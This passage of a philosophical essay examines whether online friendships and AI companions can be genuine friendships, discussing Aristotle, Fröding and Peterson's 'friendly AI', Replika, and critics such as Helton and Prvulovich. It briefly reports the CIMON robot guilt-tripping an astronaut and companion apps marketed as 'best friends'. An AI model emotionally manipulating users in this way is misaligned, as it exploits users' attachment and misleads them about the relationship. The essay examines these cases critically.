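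The students' impressions were fairly accurate, and generally more accurate than impressions of strangers in other settings. But the sites made their owners seem somewhat closer to their ideal selves in extraversion and agreeableness. Bülow and Felix leave this out when they cite the study as evidence that people express their identity online without manipulating it. The difference matters here because agreeableness, which includes warmth and consideration for others, is the closest of the five traits to a moral virtue.

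Bülow and Felix also cite a 2008 study by Gosling, Gaddis and Vazire, which found that a Facebook profile generally represents its owner's personality well. In related work, the same researchers found that observers agreed most closely with profile owners about extraversion and openness, and least about emotional stability. A profile would more naturally show that someone likes parties and foreign films than how she behaves under stress.

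These studies are good evidence against the idea that people generally invent a false self online. They don't show whether online friends know each other's virtues, because someone can be outgoing, organised and curious and still be unjust. They also measure only what a stranger learns from a page. A friend will usually learn much more from years of conversation, though she may also be more inclined to see what she hopes to see.

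Kaliarnta cites a 2002 study by McKenna, Green and Gleason, in which people who were shy, socially anxious or lacking in social skills reported that they could express their "true" selves better online and had formed close relationships there. Most of these relationships were still intact when the researchers followed up two years later. This makes it unlikely that such relationships usually rest on illusions that soon collapse. But Kaliarnta doesn't say how many of the pairs had met in person by then, and Fröding and Peterson would expect the friendships that moved offline to do well. Two years is also short by Aristotle's standards, and friendships of pleasure can easily last that long.

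More recent research hasn't settled the matter. Yong and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that people often find it easier to disclose things online, where they feel fewer social constraints. But in some comparisons of online and offline friendships the difference in quality shrinks over time, while in others it remains. Yong and colleagues also mention a survey of Americans, South Koreans and Japanese people in which self-disclosure was associated with better online relationships in all three groups, but with greater trust only among the Americans.

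They also describe the communication researcher Joseph Walther's "hyperpersonal" model, in which people who communicate through computers can become closer than people who meet in person. Walther's explanation partly supports Fröding and Peterson, although defenders of online friendship may welcome the model. He thinks such closeness arises partly because writers choose what to show and readers fill in the gaps favourably. Two people can therefore feel very close because each has idealised the other, which friends must not do according to step 1.

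### How much must friends know?

Munn and Weijers object that Fröding and Peterson's standard would rule out nearly all in-person friendships too. Few people are fully virtuous, and most find it hard to be honest even with themselves. The standard is indeed very high, since Fröding and Peterson say both friends must be "fine, noble and excellent in every aspect".

Fröding and Peterson could reply that the best friendships are rare for Aristotle too, and that they claim only that traditional friendships *can* be genuine. This answers the objection about virtue but not the one about knowledge. Even two excellent people who have been neighbours for forty years don't know everything about each other, so if genuine friendship requires full knowledge, no friendship is genuine.

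Munn and Weijers also suggest that ignorance about a friend isn't a problem as long as she has good intentions. A friend who lies to you about your surprise party does nothing wrong, but it is wrong for her to promise to look after your house while secretly planning a wild party there. This distinction between harmless and harmful deception is sensible, but you can only rely on a friend's good intentions if you know her well enough to tell that she has them. So some knowledge of her character matters, even on their view.

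Fröding and Peterson therefore face a dilemma. If the best friendship requires complete knowledge of each other, traditional friendships fail condition (iii) too, so the condition does not distinguish them from virtual ones. If it requires only a good deal of knowledge, the limits of online contact make virtual friends less likely to know each other well enough, but two people who are frank, patient and in touch for long enough still could. This second option is compatible with Grasso's view that the best virtual friendships fall short of the best traditional ones, but not with the claim that virtual friendships cannot be genuine.

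Some recent work drops the requirement of mutual knowledge. Cabural (2025), in *Social media friendship and moral development*, starts from the Confucian philosopher Mencius's advice that people who have already befriended the finest of their contemporaries should befriend the ancients by reading their works. Mencius said these readers must also ask what sort of people the ancients were and examine the times they lived in. Cabural thinks people can improve morally in a similar way by following someone on social media, learning from what they see and reflecting on it critically. He admits that the ancients were often moral exemplars and that the people we follow may not be.

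Cabural gives a reasonable account of how we can learn from people we know only in part. But it doesn't show that virtual friendship can be friendship in Aristotle's sense, because Confucius cannot return a reader's goodwill, and someone with a million followers doesn't know most of them exist. Cabural deliberately sets reciprocity aside, so he is largely discussing a different relationship from the one Fröding and Peterson have in mind.

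Fröding and Peterson could best escape the dilemma by naming some knowledge that the best friendship needs and that people can get in person but not online. The most plausible candidate is knowledge of how a friend treats other people, such as a waiter who brings the wrong order or a parent who repeats himself, when she isn't presenting herself to anyone. Jade, for example, never sees Pete at dinner with his wife. But people who play online games together do see some of how their friends treat others, and plenty of friends who meet every week in the same café have never seen each other at home.

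## Lesser friendships and friendly machines

Fröding and Peterson deny that virtual friendship can be of the best kind, but they don't think this makes it worthless. They say people can have good reason to pursue lesser friendships, as long as they don't mistake them for the best kind.

### Claudia and Daniella

They illustrate this with two more of Alice's online friends. Alice met Claudia in a chat forum on LinkedIn, a site for professional contacts. Both are lawyers, and they have sometimes recommended each other to potential clients. Alice discusses gardening with Daniella on Facebook several times a week. She enjoys this, especially when Daniella praises the pictures of her garden. She doesn't know that Daniella praises them only to get gardening secrets out of her, or that Daniella's own garden has improved greatly as a result.

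Fröding and Peterson conclude that Alice's friendship with Claudia has some value, because it is honest and useful to both women, while her friendship with Daniella has no moral value and may even harm Alice. They add that professional networks can be a good place for lesser friendships, but that social networks "do not even meet the criteria" for these, because they lead some users to expect deep friendships that they won't get.

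The two cases can't support this lesson, because they differ in honesty as well as in platform. Suppose the women swap motives. Claudia praises Alice's legal work on LinkedIn only to get clients from her, with no intention of sending any back. Daniella tells Alice on Facebook that she would love some advice about her roses, and offers cuttings in return. The LinkedIn friendship is now the worthless one, and the Facebook friendship is a good friendship of advantage.

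Aristotle has a better account of what is wrong with Daniella. In Book IX of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (1165b), he says that if you wrongly think someone loves you for your character, and he did nothing to suggest it, you have only yourself to blame. But if he pretended, you have more right to complain of him than of someone who forges money, because what he counterfeited is more valuable. Daniella is a forger in this sense, and would be one even if she had praised the roses in person, over the garden fence. Kaliarnta similarly objects that people often have hidden motives offline too, and that this doesn't stop people from making friends there.

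Fröding and Peterson could reply that social networks themselves mislead people, whatever Daniella does. Kaliarnta answers this separate charge against the company with evidence about how people use Facebook. Facebook told users on its help pages to send friend requests only to people they knew personally, and a 2005 study estimated that about 30% of users added strangers. She also cites danah boyd's finding that users understand that a "friend" on such a site may be a relative, a classmate or someone they have never met.

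The 2005 figure is old, and 30% is a lot of people. But if most Facebook contacts know each other offline, the worry about false expectations applies to far fewer friendships than Fröding and Peterson suggest. Many of the friendships between people who know each other offline would count as traditional by the paper's definition.

### The comparison with alternative medicine

Fröding and Peterson compare social networks to questionable forms of alternative medicine. Such a remedy may be toxic, and a patient may take it instead of a treatment that works. Similarly, Alice may end up feeling betrayed by Daniella and may neglect better ways of finding friends.

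The betrayal comes from Daniella's dishonesty, so it doesn't count against online friendship in general. The neglect could also affect people with honest online friends, but only if they would otherwise have spent that time on in-person friendships. Fröding and Peterson write that Daniella fails to cure Alice's "social isolation", though nothing in their story suggests that Alice is isolated. Kaliarnta complains that they offer no data for the comparison. She cites Dutch research by Schols (2015), which found that teenagers' everyday internet use helped their offline relationships.

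More recent evidence is mixed. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Respondents felt that their digital friendships complemented rather than replaced their in-person ones, which counts against the worry about neglect. But respondents with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often, while the quality of online-only friendships had no comparable link to loneliness. This gives Fröding and Peterson some support, if the "medicine" is supposed to treat loneliness. However, the finding is only a correlation, and lonely people may be more likely to look for friends online.

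### Can a lesser friendship have moral value?

The verdict on Claudia is awkward for Fröding and Peterson's claim that only traditional friendship can be morally valuable. Alice met Claudia online, and the story mentions no meetings in person, so their friendship seems to be virtual. Yet Fröding and Peterson say it has some value while drawing a moral contrast with Daniella.

Fröding and Peterson may be using "morally valuable" to mean "virtuous", since they write early in the paper that a morally valuable friendship is "hence virtuous". That would make the claim consistent with the verdict on Claudia, but it would also make the conclusion much less interesting. The conclusion would then be only that virtual friendships are not virtue friendships, which leaves open whether they could do people a great deal of moral good.

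Kristjánsson argues that friendships of advantage often have moral value. Aristotle distinguishes several moral conditions below full virtue. A continent person does the right thing although he is tempted not to, an incontinent person gives in against his better judgement, and a vicious person doesn't even see that he is doing wrong. Friends of advantage, Kristjánsson says, can help each other move from vice to incontinence, or from incontinence to continence. Suppose two gamblers meet on an internet forum and agree to message each other whenever they want to bet. They may know little else about each other, and may lose touch once they no longer need the help. Each is still a better person for the friendship, and it is hard to see why this shouldn't count as moral value.

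### As-if friendship

Fröding and Peterson returned to Aristotle's lesser friendships in *Friendly AI* (online 2020, print 2021), where they ask how machines that keep people company should behave. They start with CIMON, a talking robot that the German branch of Airbus designed for the International Space Station. In a 2018 demonstration, the astronaut Alexander Gerst asked CIMON to play his favourite song and then couldn't get it to stop. It accused him of being mean and asked, "Don't you like it here with me?"

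Fröding and Peterson don't think people can be friends with current or near-future AI, because friendship requires reciprocity, which they consider beyond such machines. But they note that being friendly takes less than being a friend. The staff at a coffee shop are friendly when they are helpful and wish you well, and nobody expects them to confront you about your drinking, as a friend might have to. A machine could likewise mimic "a sufficient number of aspects" of friendship, which Fröding and Peterson call *as-if friendship*. They don't say how many aspects would be sufficient.

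They distinguish three ways in which an AI can be programmed to behave:

- A **slave AI** behaves as if a human master controlled it. Fröding and Peterson worry that people already think of assistants such as Siri and Alexa in this way.
- A **utility AI** behaves as if it were promoting the common good. On a rainy morning, it might tell a car owner that the bus is quicker and cheaper, and remind him that it pollutes less.
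- A **social AI** behaves as if it were the user's friend. If the user keeps lying on social media, it might flag the lie, explain what is wrong with it and help him practise being honest.

Fröding and Peterson want utility and social AIs to replace slave AIs for the sake of the users. They assume that the machines themselves have no moral standing. People become virtuous by practising, and giving orders to something that never objects is bad practice. They also fear that the habit will spread. A customer chatting on an airline's website may not know whether she is talking to a person or a program, and if she is used to bossing programs about, she may be rude to a person. Fröding and Peterson therefore reject Isaac Asimov's fictional law that robots must obey human orders unless obeying would harm someone. A friendly machine should sometimes refuse, for example if someone orders it to manipulate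 an election.

Fröding and Peterson concede that their claim about habits spreading rests on empirical assumptions. They support it only by comparison with violent films and video games, whose effects on behaviour are disputed. As with the alternative medicine example, they give no data for a psychological claim, though this one is at least testable.

Fröding and Peterson present their proposal, *virtue alignment*, as an alternative to *value alignment*, the project of making AI systems act according to human values. People disagree about which values these are and how to weigh them. Fröding and Peterson suggest that developers instead choose examples of virtuous behaviour and train the AI to imitate them. This may be easier than listing every value, but it doesn't avoid the disagreement, because people who disagree about values will often disagree about which examples are virtuous. For example,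 they may disagree about whether it is honest or unkind to tell a user that his novel is bad.

### What the machine lacks

Fröding and Peterson model both kinds of friendly AI on friendships of pleasure and advantage. They exclude friendship based on mutual admiration because it would require reciprocity and possibly complete virtue. They treat the lesser friendships more generously than in 2012, and now credit Cooper with the view that these can contain real goodwill.

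They don't pretend that every lesser friendship does. In one of their examples, Dr Mona lets Ana jump the queue at the emergency room, and Ana, a piano teacher, gives her free lessons. They suggest that mutual exploitation may drown out whatever goodwill the two women have. (The other patients in the queue might have a further complaint.)

The appeal to reciprocity doesn't explain why a machine should imitate only the lesser kinds of friendship. Aristotle's general definition requires mutual goodwill in every friendship, so a machine without goodwill can't have a friendship of pleasure or advantage either. And if the machine only has to mimic friendship, it could mimic admiration as easily as well-wishing. Fröding and Peterson also expect the social AI to contradict, criticise and reprimand the user to improve his character, which is a duty of a virtue friend but not of a friend you like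 for his jokes.

A machine companion is much further from friendship than an online friend is. In 2012 Fröding and Peterson granted that online friends can meet condition (i), mutual recognition. A machine can't, because it is not human and, in their view, can't recognise anyone as a friend. Betty hides her injury from Alice but does care what Alice thinks of her, whereas CIMON's question to Gerst was not evidence that it cared whether he liked its company.

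### Would friendly machines make people better?

In 2021 Oliver Li agreed that AI systems should be friendly, but doubted that this would promote human virtue as much as Fröding and Peterson hope. He argues that the effect depends on the user's character. An adult with settled virtues won't become cruel because a machine is submissive, and a cruel adult may treat even a friendly machine badly, since he knows it can't suffer. Children are still forming their characters, but they may also learn they can mistreat a machine without hurting anyone. Li adds that children develop emotional skills through attachment to beings with emotions, which he assumes these machines lack.

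The point about settled adults is the weakest of these, because Fröding and Peterson say that people must keep exercising their virtues to maintain them, and Li himself admits that people never entirely stop developing.

Li's best objection concerns the people whom machines replace. In Sweden, he says, many public buildings have doors that open at the press of a button. This is good for disabled people, but it means that others rarely get to hold a door for someone and may not realise that anyone needs help. Similarly, if machines look after children and the elderly, fewer people will learn patience and kindness by caring for them. Fröding and Peterson expect machines to replace many human contacts and want the machines to give people some of the practice they lose. Li shows that making the machines friendlier won't fully solve this problem, because a daughter whose father has a charming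 robot may visit him less.

### Apps sold as friends

Fröding and Peterson want a friendly AI to display "sincere well-wishing" that it doesn't have, which is uncomfortably close to what Daniella does. The difference is that Alice believes Daniella, whereas they say that users should recognise that a friendly AI is a machine.

Some companies make that harder. Helton (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend* that Replika describes its core product, a companion chatbot, as an "AI best friend". In the Gallup survey that Gault reports, 33% of the young people had used AI as a companion. Fröding and Peterson (2012) don't discuss companion apps, but their objection to false expectations seems to fit these apps better than it fits Facebook. Facebook connects people who may become real friends, while a companion app offers a chatbot as the friend. If the chatbot can't be a friend, the company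 is promising something it can't deliver.

This inference holds only if the promise is false and users believe it. Philosophers disagree about whether the promise is false, and many users may not believe it.

### Are people already friends with AI?

Weijers and Munn (2022), in *Human-AI friendship*, argue that the promise is true. They had already defined friendship by positive intentions on both sides and a clear majority of rewarding interactions. Here they defend leaving feelings out of the definition, against philosophers such as Fröding and Peterson who require them. Suppose Shelly and Sam both wish their friend Charlie well, but Shelly is much more emotional. When someone close to Charlie dies, Shelly is too distraught to help, while Sam comes to support him. Weijers and Munn conclude that feelings matter only because they usually lead to caring intentions and behaviour. They add that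 people with depersonalisation disorder may be unable to feel love although they value their families, and that it would be wrong to say such people can't be friends with anyone.

Weijers and Munn then apply their definition to Replika. They argue that users wish their chatbots well, since some check how the chatbot is feeling and try to support it. The chatbot's programmed goal of benefiting the user counts as a positive intention, and the user's good ratings count as rewards for the chatbot. Weijers and Munn answer the objection that the chatbot is only programmed to care by saying that genes and upbringing "program" people's preferences too. They conclude that some people are already friends with AI. In *Human–AI friendship is possible and can be good*, Munn and Weijers (2025) add that such friendships can benefit users, for instance by giving them the experience of emotional support.

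The argument about feelings is fairly convincing, but it doesn't extend to Replika. Sam feels less than Shelly but still cares what happens to Charlie, and someone with depersonalisation disorder may still value her family for its own sake. Neither case shows that a programmed goal is enough, since nobody thinks a satnav programmed to get you home wishes you well.

Prvulovich (2025), in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, objects that the definition is too broad even for humans. A nurse may have caring intentions towards a patient who likes her and enjoys her visits without the two being friends. He thinks people want their friends to see them as special, not just wish them well. John Danaher argues that we can judge whether our human friends care only by their behaviour, so we should judge robots by the same standard. Prvulovich replies that we also know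 what kind of thing we are dealing with. An audience knows that an actor is acting, even if his grief looks perfect. He thinks that what we know about how language models work should make us similarly doubtful about their displays of affection.

Helton argues that a person and a language model can't be friends, because neither can meet the requirements of friendship. Friends must care about each other for their own sakes, and that care must dispose them to look after each other. A language model can comfort someone, but Helton thinks it doesn't care about her, because it has no consciousness, passions or deep values. The user may care about the model, but she can't look after it for its own sake, because it has no interests of its own. You can look after a car by having it serviced, but the car's "interest" in running well comes only from its function and its owner's needs. *With friends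 like these*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Topoi*, similarly argues that you can't be friends with an AI because you can't sensibly be a friend to one.

Helton's argument depends on language models having no interests of their own, which she largely assumes. When a reader asked why desires wouldn't be enough to give a model interests, she answered that desires probably require experiences such as pleasure and pain, which she thinks no language model has. People who think that a model could have desires without experiences, or that it might have experiences, will not be persuaded. But their objection would not show that Weijers and Munn are right to say that friendship is possible even if the AI feels nothing.

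### What if the user knows?

If Helton is right, the promise of an AI friend is false, which meets the first condition for extending the 2012 objection. The second condition is that users believe the promise. In *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship* (2026), Helton argues that something is wrong even when they don't. She describes people who judge that a chatbot doesn't care about them but keep experiencing the relationship as if it did. In her view, they are trying to use one of the most valuable human capacities, the capacity for friendship, and with a chatbot the attempt fails. She holds that this is bad in itself, as it is when someone who sincerely wants knowledge puts her effort into a pseudo-science, but allows that relief from loneliness may sometimes outweigh it.

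The philosopher Luke Roelofs replied that blocking someone's path is wrong, but tying your own legs together because you want to is not. Someone who knows that a chatbot can't be her friend, and talks to it to feel less lonely, may be getting what she wants. This seems right about people who are content with the imitation, but it doesn't help those who want the chatbot to love them back and can't stop hoping that it does, even though they know better.

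Helton exempts people who use a chatbot for practice, such as a shy person rehearsing a conversation. Fröding and Peterson describe their social AI as a coach and a partner in practising the virtues, so its users would often be exempt. But they also want it to behave as if it were loyal and valued the user for his own sake. The better it does this, the harder it will be for a lonely user to keep treating it as practice.
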